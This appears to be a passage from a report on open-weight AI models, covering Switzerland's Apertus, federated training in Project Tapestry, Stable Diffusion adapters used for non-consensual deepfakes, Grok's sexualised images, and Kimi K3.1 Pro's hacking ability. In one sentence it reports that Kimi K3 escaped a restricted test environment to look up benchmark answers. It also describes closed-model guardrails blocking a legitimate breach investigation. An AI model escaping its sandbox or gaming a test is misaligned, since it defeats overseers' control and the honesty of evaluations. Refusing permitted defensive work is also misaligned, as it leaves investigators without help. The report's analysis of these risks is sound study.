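The public can use the larger version of Apertus through a chat site run by the non-profit Public AI. But the users CSCS describes are institutions with specific tasks, and some employ people who can build tools around the model. There is little evidence that many Swiss people use Apertus instead of ChatGPT or Gemini for everyday questions.

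There is also little independent evidence on whether Apertus serves Swiss languages better than commercial models do. This is plausible because Apertus was trained on Swiss German and Romansh, while companies have little to gain from serving so few speakers. But a large commercial model may have learned a small language well enough from less text, and the number of languages in a training set does not measure how well a model writes any of them. In a fair test, both models would answer the same questions in Romansh, and native speakers would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

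A service for dairy farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat handles language differently. It answers questions about animal health, breeding, milk and government schemes by phone and chat, using open-weight models on machines the operators control. Dwevedi (2026) explains in *How far can you get without fine-tuning?* that the models reason in English and a separate part of the system translates. The operators also built a glossary of specialised terms, and they can replace the translation software without changing the rest of the system.

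The helpline is useful because farmers can ask questions in their own language. It does not need a model trained on Gujarati culture, and its operators did not fine-tune one. An open model can make information available in a neglected language while reasoning like every other assistant. This benefit is real but falls short of the cultural diversity LeCun wants.

### How Project Tapestry would train a shared model

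Project Tapestry, which LeCun and the AI Alliance launched in April 2026, would have many countries train one model together. It relies on federated training, a method in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. The standard version works like this:

1. A coordinator sends every site a copy of the same starting model.
2. Each site trains its copy for a while on its own text, which never leaves the site. The copies gradually become different.
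3. Each site sends its new weights to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator merges them, usually by taking an average in which sites with more data count for more.
5. The coordinator sends the merged model back, and the sites repeat the process.
6. At the end, each partner can fine-tune the shared model into one that it owns.

Suppose India has three times as much text as Australia. After a round of training, one weight is 0.52 in India's copy and 0.40 in Australia's. The merged value is 0.75 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.49. The coordinator does the same for every weight in the model.

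Frequent merging keeps the copies from drifting too far apart, but it is slow. For a model the size of the larger Apertus, stored at two bytes per weight, each site would have to send about 140 gigabytes at each merge. Weighting the average by quantity of text also gives the countries with the most text the most influence, which could disadvantage the small languages the project hopes to protect. The partners could choose other proportions, but they would have to agree on them.

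Keeping training text within a country does not make it completely private, because a model can memorise passages and someone with the weights may be able to extract them. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit* describes a proposal called "Visit, Don't Move", in which the weights are moved into a secure, locally controlled computing environment, trained there and then removed. This would prevent a company from copying the raw data, but the country could not easily take back what the model had learned from it.

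### What Tapestry has built

The first results came on 1 September 2026. The state-backed Indian developer BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, and two other sites, in Sydney and Virginia, trained and tuned shared models without moving their data. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports what they learned, including what went wrong.

Merging half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. Unequal equipment also caused trouble. The Indian site had more processors and a faster network than the Australian one, finished its data first and received only a couple of updates from its partner. It therefore benefited little from the Australian site's training, and a federation of countries with very unequal computing power could easily have the same problem. The system did cope well with lost connections, because each site continued from the latest update it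 had.

The most important result for LeCun's argument was that training a model further on culturally specific text changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A model that gives Indian answers to a questionnaire but the usual answers to everything else would add little to cultural variety. The researchers had already found in the experiments on metaphors that a few examples of a new idea hardly affect a model. More text or another kind of training may work better, and the researchers made this one of the main questions for the project's next stage, scheduled for September to November.

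Most of Tapestry is still a plan. The partners intended to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to begin early use in industry and government in the first half of 2027. They would attempt a frontier model in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if they have enough money, data and computing power. They are still working out how to govern the project and what legal rules should apply to the data.

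When LeCun was asked at VivaTech when Tapestry would happen, he replied, "It's happening now," and pointed to existing national models from Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. These models are evidence that governments will pay for open models, but the countries built them separately, so they aren't evidence that governments can train one together.

Like the derivatives of Llama, Tapestry depends for now on companies continuing to supply open-weight models, because its early work starts from an existing one. If it succeeds in training its own model, many countries' assistants would still share one base, but the partners, unlike Qwen's users, would have some say in how that base is made.

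### Whether public models trail too far to matter

Public models such as Apertus are far behind the best closed models. AI Central cites an estimate that the best open-weight models, all made by companies, were about four months behind in June 2026, and Interconnects puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months. Apertus has a fraction of those companies' computing power and is further behind, so it is unlikely to attract many people who want the best assistant.

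Tapestry's organisers accept much of this objection. In the report on their first workshop, held in Paris in May, the AI Alliance wrote that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance". On the project's technical site, it adds that people will not use a model that works poorly in their language or lacks information about their laws. Schlag's team argues instead that a trustworthy model can be useful without being among the best.

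For well-defined jobs, the Swiss team seems to be right. Translating official documents or searching parliamentary records does not require a model that can do research mathematics. LeCun himself told the UN audience that small, simple models could handle many farming tasks. Interconnects goes further, arguing that open developers should stop trying to match the most advanced models and instead build small ones that do one to three tasks extremely well, at perhaps a hundredth of the cost of a large closed model. These models would complement closed assistants rather than replace them.

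Language is a less certain case. A translation for a cantonal office may need only competent Italian and German, but somebody who asks an assistant in Romansh about a medical problem needs good medical reasoning as well as good Romansh. A model designed to support Romansh could still serve that person worse if its reasoning is weaker. The Gujarati helpline avoids this trade-off by handling language and reasoning separately, which was possible only because capable open-weight models were available to do the reasoning.

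Governments can also spend more than Switzerland has. India has given BharatGen 13,640 of Nvidia's H100 processors and nearly 10 billion rupees, according to Analytics India Magazine. BharatGen's early text model had 2.9 billion weights, and BharatGen now aims to build one with a trillion. That model would be closer in size to those of the leading companies, though their models will have improved by the time it is ready.

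A public model can be useful as a reserve without matching the companies' models. If every company stopped releasing weights, Ticino could keep translating its documents, and the Swiss team would still have the data, code and trained staff to build another version. Keeping that ability requires steady funding, which a government may be tempted to cut while companies are giving away better models.

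## Stable Diffusion: more styles, and sexual images made without consent

Public language models such as Apertus need government money, but many people can adapt an image generator on a home computer. Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, was the first large image generator that anyone could download. The start-up Stability AI released it in August 2022, and hundreds of thousands of adaptations followed. Many added new styles, and tens of thousands produced likenesses of real people, mostly women, with no sign that those people had agreed.

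### The release in August 2022

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the development of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* presented the model as a way for billions of people to make art. Stability AI first gave it to about a thousand researchers, without the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the plan to release it publicly without such filters was already controversial.

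The public version came with a licence that prohibited illegal uses, false information and discrimination, and a program that checked finished pictures and removed unwanted ones. Users could "readily" adjust that program, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Like the filters in DeepSeek's app, the program was outside the model's weights, so it restricted only people who left it running.

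Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, reported that within six days people had built a graphical interface for running the model at home and an early Photoshop plug-in, and had written instructions for using the model on Apple computers. They could also turn a rough sketch into a finished picture, which Stability AI's own website did not yet offer. One user drew a dome in a desert with Microsoft Paint and got back a detailed futuristic city with the same layout. Willison had never managed to get an exact composition from DALL-E using words alone.

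Willison was also uneasy because the model had been trained on pictures collected from the web without their makers' consent. Some of the styles it could produce came from artists who might now lose work to it.

### How an adapter works

Developers train this kind of model by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes it in steps, guided by the words of the request.

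Retraining a whole model to draw in a new style takes a lot of computing power. Most people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small adapter file. Suppose W is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The adapted table is

W′ = W + BA

where B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying B by A produces a change for every one of the million weights, but training has to find only 8,000 + 8,000 = 16,000 numbers. The limitation is that all the changes must be combinations of eight patterns, which is often enough for one style, character or subject. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

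An adapter can learn a style or subject from as few as 10 to 20 pictures, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). An illustrator could make one from a single sketchbook. Experiments by Fortier and colleagues suggest that a language model needs much more material to learn an unfamiliar idea.

### Whether adapters widened the range of images

Civitai is the main site for sharing image adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of 221,304 adapters and 9,948 complete models published there by January 2025, along with more than 40 million images. The 30 most downloaded adapters included ones for Chinese ink painting, black-and-white manga drawings and toy figurines. The most popular, with 594,253 downloads, steers the model away from common flaws.

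But the same themes recurred. Uploaders tagged half of the models "character", 32% "anime" and 29% "woman". In a sample of about 40,000 images, a program that estimates age and sex found more than six female figures for every male one, and their average age was about 24. The share of images that Civitai rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The rating seems to cover everything not suitable for all ages, including some fairly mild pictures. Classifiers that detect such images also wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men.

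Wagner and Cetinic also prompted the ten most downloaded complete models with the single word "woman" and then "man". The models mostly drew the women nude and often drew the men in professional clothes. Stable Diffusion had a gender bias too, but the popular derivatives exaggerated it.

Captioning software is part of the explanation. Training an adapter requires a caption for every picture, and many people have a program write them. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning program for about 11,000 popular models. More than 70% of these models had captions that used the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual terms and few for nature or art history. So even when people wanted quite different things from their adapters, their pictures were often captioned in the same limited vocabulary.

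This is evidence of repetition, but it does not prove that adapters failed to widen the range of pictures. The "character" tag could cover thousands of characters, and nobody in this research measured how varied the pictures were before and after adapters became common. Adapters probably added many possibilities while most users kept using a few of them. That still helps someone who wants an ink-painting style, because a less popular adapter works as well as a popular one.

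### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Wagner and Cetinic counted almost as many, 33,804, using a different label, which marks models of real people. These made up 15% of all the adapters on the site.

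Many of the "celebrities" were not very famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags connecting the person with Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled 2,083 of them by hand as imitations of real people, and 96% of these depicted women.

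The problem grew when open models improved. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and by December, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai imitated a real person. Overall, such models made up 29% of the Flux versions in the study, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions.

These numbers do not measure how many sexual images people made. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. Some users must have wanted only a portrait or a joke, but one downloaded model can produce any number of images, and the study could not count models that people shared privately. Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models, for ethical reasons.

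Paid requests show people's intentions more clearly. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined rewards that Civitai users offered for new material. Most of the requests were for adapters, including some for explicit content and some for particular real people. The buyer of an adapter gets a tool that can be reused and passed on, rather than a single picture.

### Counts of child abuse images

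The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed, has counted AI-made ones since 2023. The table combines the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) with the half-year figure in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

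| Period | Realistic AI-made images | Realistic AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | no comparable figure |

The 2024 figure for images is calculated from the IWF's statement that the combined total rose by 14% in 2025. Still images must have fallen by about a third that year while videos increased enormously, so the increase that made 2025 a record year came entirely from video. In 2026 images rose again, passing the previous year's total within six months. AI-made images were only 1% of all the abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025, but the IWF notes that offenders often train models on pictures of real victims.

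The IWF counts what its analysts find, so the totals depend partly on where they look. The figures also don't distinguish between open and closed models. However, the IWF identified subscription sites offering AI models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims. These were most likely adapted from open models, because the owner of a closed model can refuse to host them.

British children also made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may not have involved AI.

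### Cleaning the training data

In 2023 David Thiel and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection group Thorn found child sexual abuse images in the LAION datasets, huge collections of captioned web pictures. The first versions of Stable Diffusion had been trained on a LAION dataset. LAION withdrew the datasets and later released cleaned versions.

The cleaning was clearly right and can help developers who train new models, but it does not change existing models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their study, more than a year after the discovery. Wagner and Cetinic add that people train adapters on pictures they choose themselves and rarely disclose, so a cleaner base model offers limited protection.

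### Rules on hosting sites

Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models there for generating images of real people. They thought the site mostly waited for complaints before acting. Civitai's rules were looser at the time. They restricted the sample pictures on a model's page more than the model itself, so an uploader could publish a model able to make explicit images if the samples looked innocent.

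Strict enforcement seems to work better. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on either site for photorealistic pictures of minors, although such models may well circulate privately.

In 2025 Civitai banned all content depicting real people. According to Wagner and Cetinic, it presented the ban mainly as regulatory compliance, and investigators later found that about 5,000 of the models had moved to Hugging Face. That is roughly 15% of the number on Civitai in January, so the ban probably made most of them harder for a casual user to find. It could not affect the copies people had already downloaded, which run without contacting Civitai and which their owners can send to anyone.

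Moderators also struggle to tell what an adapter is for. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that hosting sites still rely heavily on the uploader's description, tags and samples. Comparing an adapted model with its base reveals many incidental changes as well as the intended one. Testing for a particular person works only if the moderator already suspects who that person is.

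Other services can intervene later. Haidra, a network that lends out computing power, blocks abusive requests on its machines with a program built on the same Danbooru vocabulary that many adapters use. StopNCII lets people make a digital fingerprint of an intimate picture of themselves, and participating social networks use the fingerprint to block copies. Neither service stops somebody from making a new picture on a private computer, but blocking a picture from a large network can spare the victim much of the harm.

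### Payments and criminal law

Payment companies can press Civitai to tighten its rules because the site sells a virtual currency called Buzz, which users also give to uploaders as tips. They have much less power over the uploaders, and none over hobbyists who give their files away. Hawkins and colleagues found that celebrity models had earned tips worth only about $1,500 in total, so most of the people who made them were evidently not doing it for the tips.

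The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child abuse material, with prison terms of up to five years. It is also banning "nudification" tools, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked. According to the IWF, AI-made abuse images are not illegal in every EU member state, and a proposed directive would change that.

A law against the models lets police act before any pictures circulate, and it could deter people from publishing adapters openly. It is harder to enforce against a file on a private computer, which police may never have a reason to search. No good measurement of the British law's effect exists yet. The IWF's count rose in the first half of 2026, but it covers material worldwide and might have risen faster without the law.

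The IWF wants governments to require companies to test models for this kind of misuse before release. Testing matters most for open models, because the developer of a closed one can add a missing safeguard later.

### Grok's sexualised images in early 2026

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users have Grok alter photographs of real people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users flooded the chatbot's account with requests to undress women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, separately estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised pictures of women.

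The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in that period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH estimated 23,000 of these showed children.

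With a sample this large, chance could shift the overall estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise, since it must come from only about 100 pictures. Errors by the classifying program are a bigger concern, and not every sexualised picture depicts a real person who objected. Even if half of the images were harmless, the feature would still have produced well over a million harmful ones in less than two weeks.

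X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people in images on 14 January, according to Newswav. The owner took 11 days to impose any limit and 16 days to address the main problem. The separate Grok app could reportedly still undress people in images after that.

### Openness and weak safeguards

Grok is closed, so this kind of abuse does not require an open model. xAI had complete control over the model and could have blocked edits to photographs of strangers from the first day. Hawkins and colleagues note that other closed image generators have filters that make such pictures harder to produce. xAI chose weak safeguards, and X's enormous audience made the consequences worse because the victim's friends and colleagues might see each picture there.

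Weak safeguards also explain part of what happened with Stable Diffusion. The website Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, but it could have done so in 2022. Wagner and Cetinic describe how it even ran a leaderboard for the makers of celebrity models, which open weights did not require it to do.

Openness added permanence and privacy. When X changed the feature, millions of users lost it at once, whereas Civitai's ban left every downloaded copy working. Researchers could estimate how many images Grok made because it posted them publicly, but nobody can count the pictures people make at home with an adapter. The owner of a closed service also has records that could help identify people who abuse it.

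How much extra harm this caused is uncertain. People faked sexual photographs with Photoshop long before 2022, and a full estimate of marginal risk would have to account for that. By 2026 an abuser with one photograph could also use Grok, without an adapter. Before then, adapters probably greatly increased the harm to women whom other tools could not depict convincingly, including those with only a small following online.

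Developers cannot easily prevent this harm while keeping the benefits of adapters, because people use the same technique to train an adapter for a painting style and one for a woman's face. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control which adapters people train. Hosting sites can still ask for evidence of consent before they publish a model of a real person, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

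## Kimi K3.1 Pro: dangerous capabilities in models that cannot be recalled

A language model that can find and exploit flaws in software could help someone break into thousands of computers, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies, just as Stability AI could not recall Stable Diffusion. Moonshot, the Beijing company whose Kimi models receive most of what US businesses spend on open models, tried to reduce this danger by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. It announced the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

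### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the extra training. It traced this to security material in the general training text and to security exercises among the tasks on which it rewarded the model. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

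Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. The model received a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The table gives the results reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

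| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model still completes 81% of the tasks. These figures are Moonshot's own, but they are believable, partly because a company that wanted to exaggerate its caution would presumably have reported a bigger drop in performance.

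The effect was probably small because breaking software and repairing it require much the same knowledge. For example, fixing a memory error and exploiting it both require understanding how the program handles memory. Moonshot also started from K3, so K3.1 Pro may have kept much of what K3 had learned about security.

It is unclear how much the filtering weakened the model's other skills. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. It also beat K3 on the company's own test of long coding tasks, 61.2% to 55.95%. The model evidently still handles ordinary coding well, but the unfiltered version might have scored higher, and only a comparison of the two versions would show the difference. The filtering probably also made the model less useful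 to people who defend software, since they often exploit a flaw themselves to confirm that it is real.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a Reuters story, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It may also have had the Chinese government in mind. China had just proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment.

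### Earlier tests of gpt-oss and filtered biology data

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that somebody would retrain the larger model to do harm, so they retrained it first, making copies as capable as possible at hacking exercises and at biology tasks related to creating threats.

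Even these copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. They were at most slightly better at biology than other open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test is more useful than counting how often the released version refuses, because it measures what someone hostile could do with the weights. But the reassuring result applied only to gpt-oss, so each new release needs its own worst-case test. By June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, according to CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

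*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, was a more ambitious attempt at filtering than Moonshot's. The researchers removed text on subjects related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of those subjects and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times what safeguards added after the main training had withstood. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, for example through a search tool.

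Moonshot's filtering came much later in training, which may be one reason it achieved less. The subject probably matters too, because dangerous biology depends a good deal on particular facts, which a filter can recognise in a text, whereas a model can learn to exploit software by learning ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the earlier success might not carry over to that size even if Moonshot filtered everything from the start.

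### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve a filter when somebody gets past it, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers who publish weights lose these options permanently. AISI is a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

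The only safeguards that stay with the weights are those the developer trained into them, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. AISI says people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. Perplexity used the same ability to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1, and no known method allows such corrections while reliably preventing people from removing safeguards.

Kimi had few effective safeguards to remove. TechInformed reported that British and American testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software or attack networks. K3.1 Pro later refused none of the tasks in AISI's simulated attacks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but its safeguards still allowed it to help develop attacks.

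Faults in the model's behaviour are equally hard to correct after release. According to Constantin, K3 escaped a restricted test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online.

The model's size limits who can run it privately. It needs more than three times as much memory as Muse Spark Open, so most people will rent access from a hosting company, which can look for abuse and close accounts. A well-funded criminal group or a government could buy or rent its own machines and avoid that supervision.

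### Marginal risk

The total harm that people could do with K3.1 Pro is the wrong measure of whether Moonshot should have released it, because some of that harm would happen anyway. Marginal risk leaves that part out:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into small companies' networks, and 50 succeed with existing tools. If a new open model would raise that number to 80, its marginal risk is 30 additional break-ins a year. If another open model had already raised the number to 75, the new model would add only 5.

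A series of releases can therefore do a lot of harm even if each one adds little. If six developers each release a model that leads to 5 more break-ins, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they have added 30. Somebody has to track the total as well as the latest addition.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months, Maier wrote. That comparison probably understates the marginal risk because it leaves out safeguards. A closed model's owner may block most criminals from using its dangerous capabilities.

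A comparison with other open models is fairer to Moonshot. On the company's own test, the released K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so it added no obvious capability to what was already available. The unfiltered version would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, so the modest reduction from filtering mattered more than it first appears. But the test covers short exploit tasks, which are only part of an attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model, in tests on whole simulated networks, which suggests that the release did add to what was openly available.

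### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. By this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

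The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider.

Two other general measures give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

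The cyber estimates overlap with these but are mostly longer. In July 2026 AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index. K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.

| What was compared | Open model | Gap | Source |
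|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | Open models as a group | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. It was also tested on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. A model may also get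 stuck because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

The open models were cheaper, though. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can use the savings to try more often, which partly makes up for a weaker model.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models trail by the six to seven months Epoch estimates, they might reach the same level in October or November 2026. These dates are only illustrative, because Epoch's estimate comes from other models and AISI warned that its July results could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

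AISI's next results, published on 8 December, roughly fitted the pattern. K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks that were better protected than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest. Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's open weights. AISI concluded that the gap between closed and open models had broadly held, while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

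K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts on a network with real-time antivirus software, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are far too few to tell which model is better. Faisal (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42 each and that AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. An ordinary customer would have faced safeguards when using Mythos 5, but apparently none when using Kimi.

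Kimi had improved quickly. In a joint British and American test that summer, K3 took full control on none of 41 tasks involving the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, TechInformed reported. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. How Moonshot keeps up is disputed. The Decoder reported that a US official had accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model.

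### Attacks with open and closed models

Test results don't show what criminals have done with a model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described an attack in which malware used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to write commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

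The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers did not have the privacy of running a downloaded copy. The commands were also fairly simple, and many other models could have written them. Releasing Qwen therefore probably added little risk, at least in this case.

Closed models have been used in more serious incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Its safeguards had failed to prevent the attacks, but it could stop them because it controlled the service.

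We cannot infer from these cases which kind of model criminals prefer. Anthropic discovered the campaign because the hackers sent their requests to its computers. If they had run an open model on their own machines, investigators might have seen the break-ins without learning that AI was involved. Few attacks with private copies of open models would be documented even if such attacks were common, so the short list of known cases is weak evidence that open models are safe.

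The wider increase in security problems is hard to attribute too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger after a wave of critical flaws became public in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". He interpreted reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that people were working hard to repair software. He also cautioned against treating a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as evidence of a new kind of harm, because that industry has always suffered many hacks. The number of disclosed flaws will rise if defenders use AI to search for them, so an increase does not necessarily mean more attacks.

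### The case for giving defenders the weights

When Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models in 2026, guardrails blocked the leading American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. Investigators have to examine the attackers' code and explain how it works, and a filter may not be able to tell their questions from an attacker's.

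This is good evidence that closed models' safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. Open release may not be the only solution, since a company with a closed model could give known security teams a version with looser filters. But those teams would need the company's approval, perhaps in the middle of an emergency, and would have to send it sensitive information about the breach. In this case, one of the companies was OpenAI, whose own models were involved.

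Open models also let people inspect software that commercial security firms neglect. Moonshot argues that more organisations can use open models to check old systems. Z.ai has offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws, though it could do this with a closed model. Z.ai acknowledges that it cannot control what people do with GLM-5.3 once they have the weights.

Independent safety research is harder without open weights. AISI lists such research among the benefits of open weights, and some of its own staff study models in ways that require them. Researchers used open weights to find the topics that fine-tuning had changed most in Qwen, and *Deep Ignorance* depended on retraining models repeatedly to see whether its filtering of training data would hold.

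Many local uses need no dangerous capability. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without any signal. Ticino's translation service is another example. A developer could serve these people with a small or specialised model that would be little help to a hacker. These uses, like many of the cultural uses LeCun has in mind, are a strong argument for open models in general, but not for releasing the weights of every frontier model.

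### Whether wide access favours defenders

Defenders in cybersecurity have an important advantage because a software company can find and fix a flaw once, then send the repair to millions of computers. But the repair takes time to reach them, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

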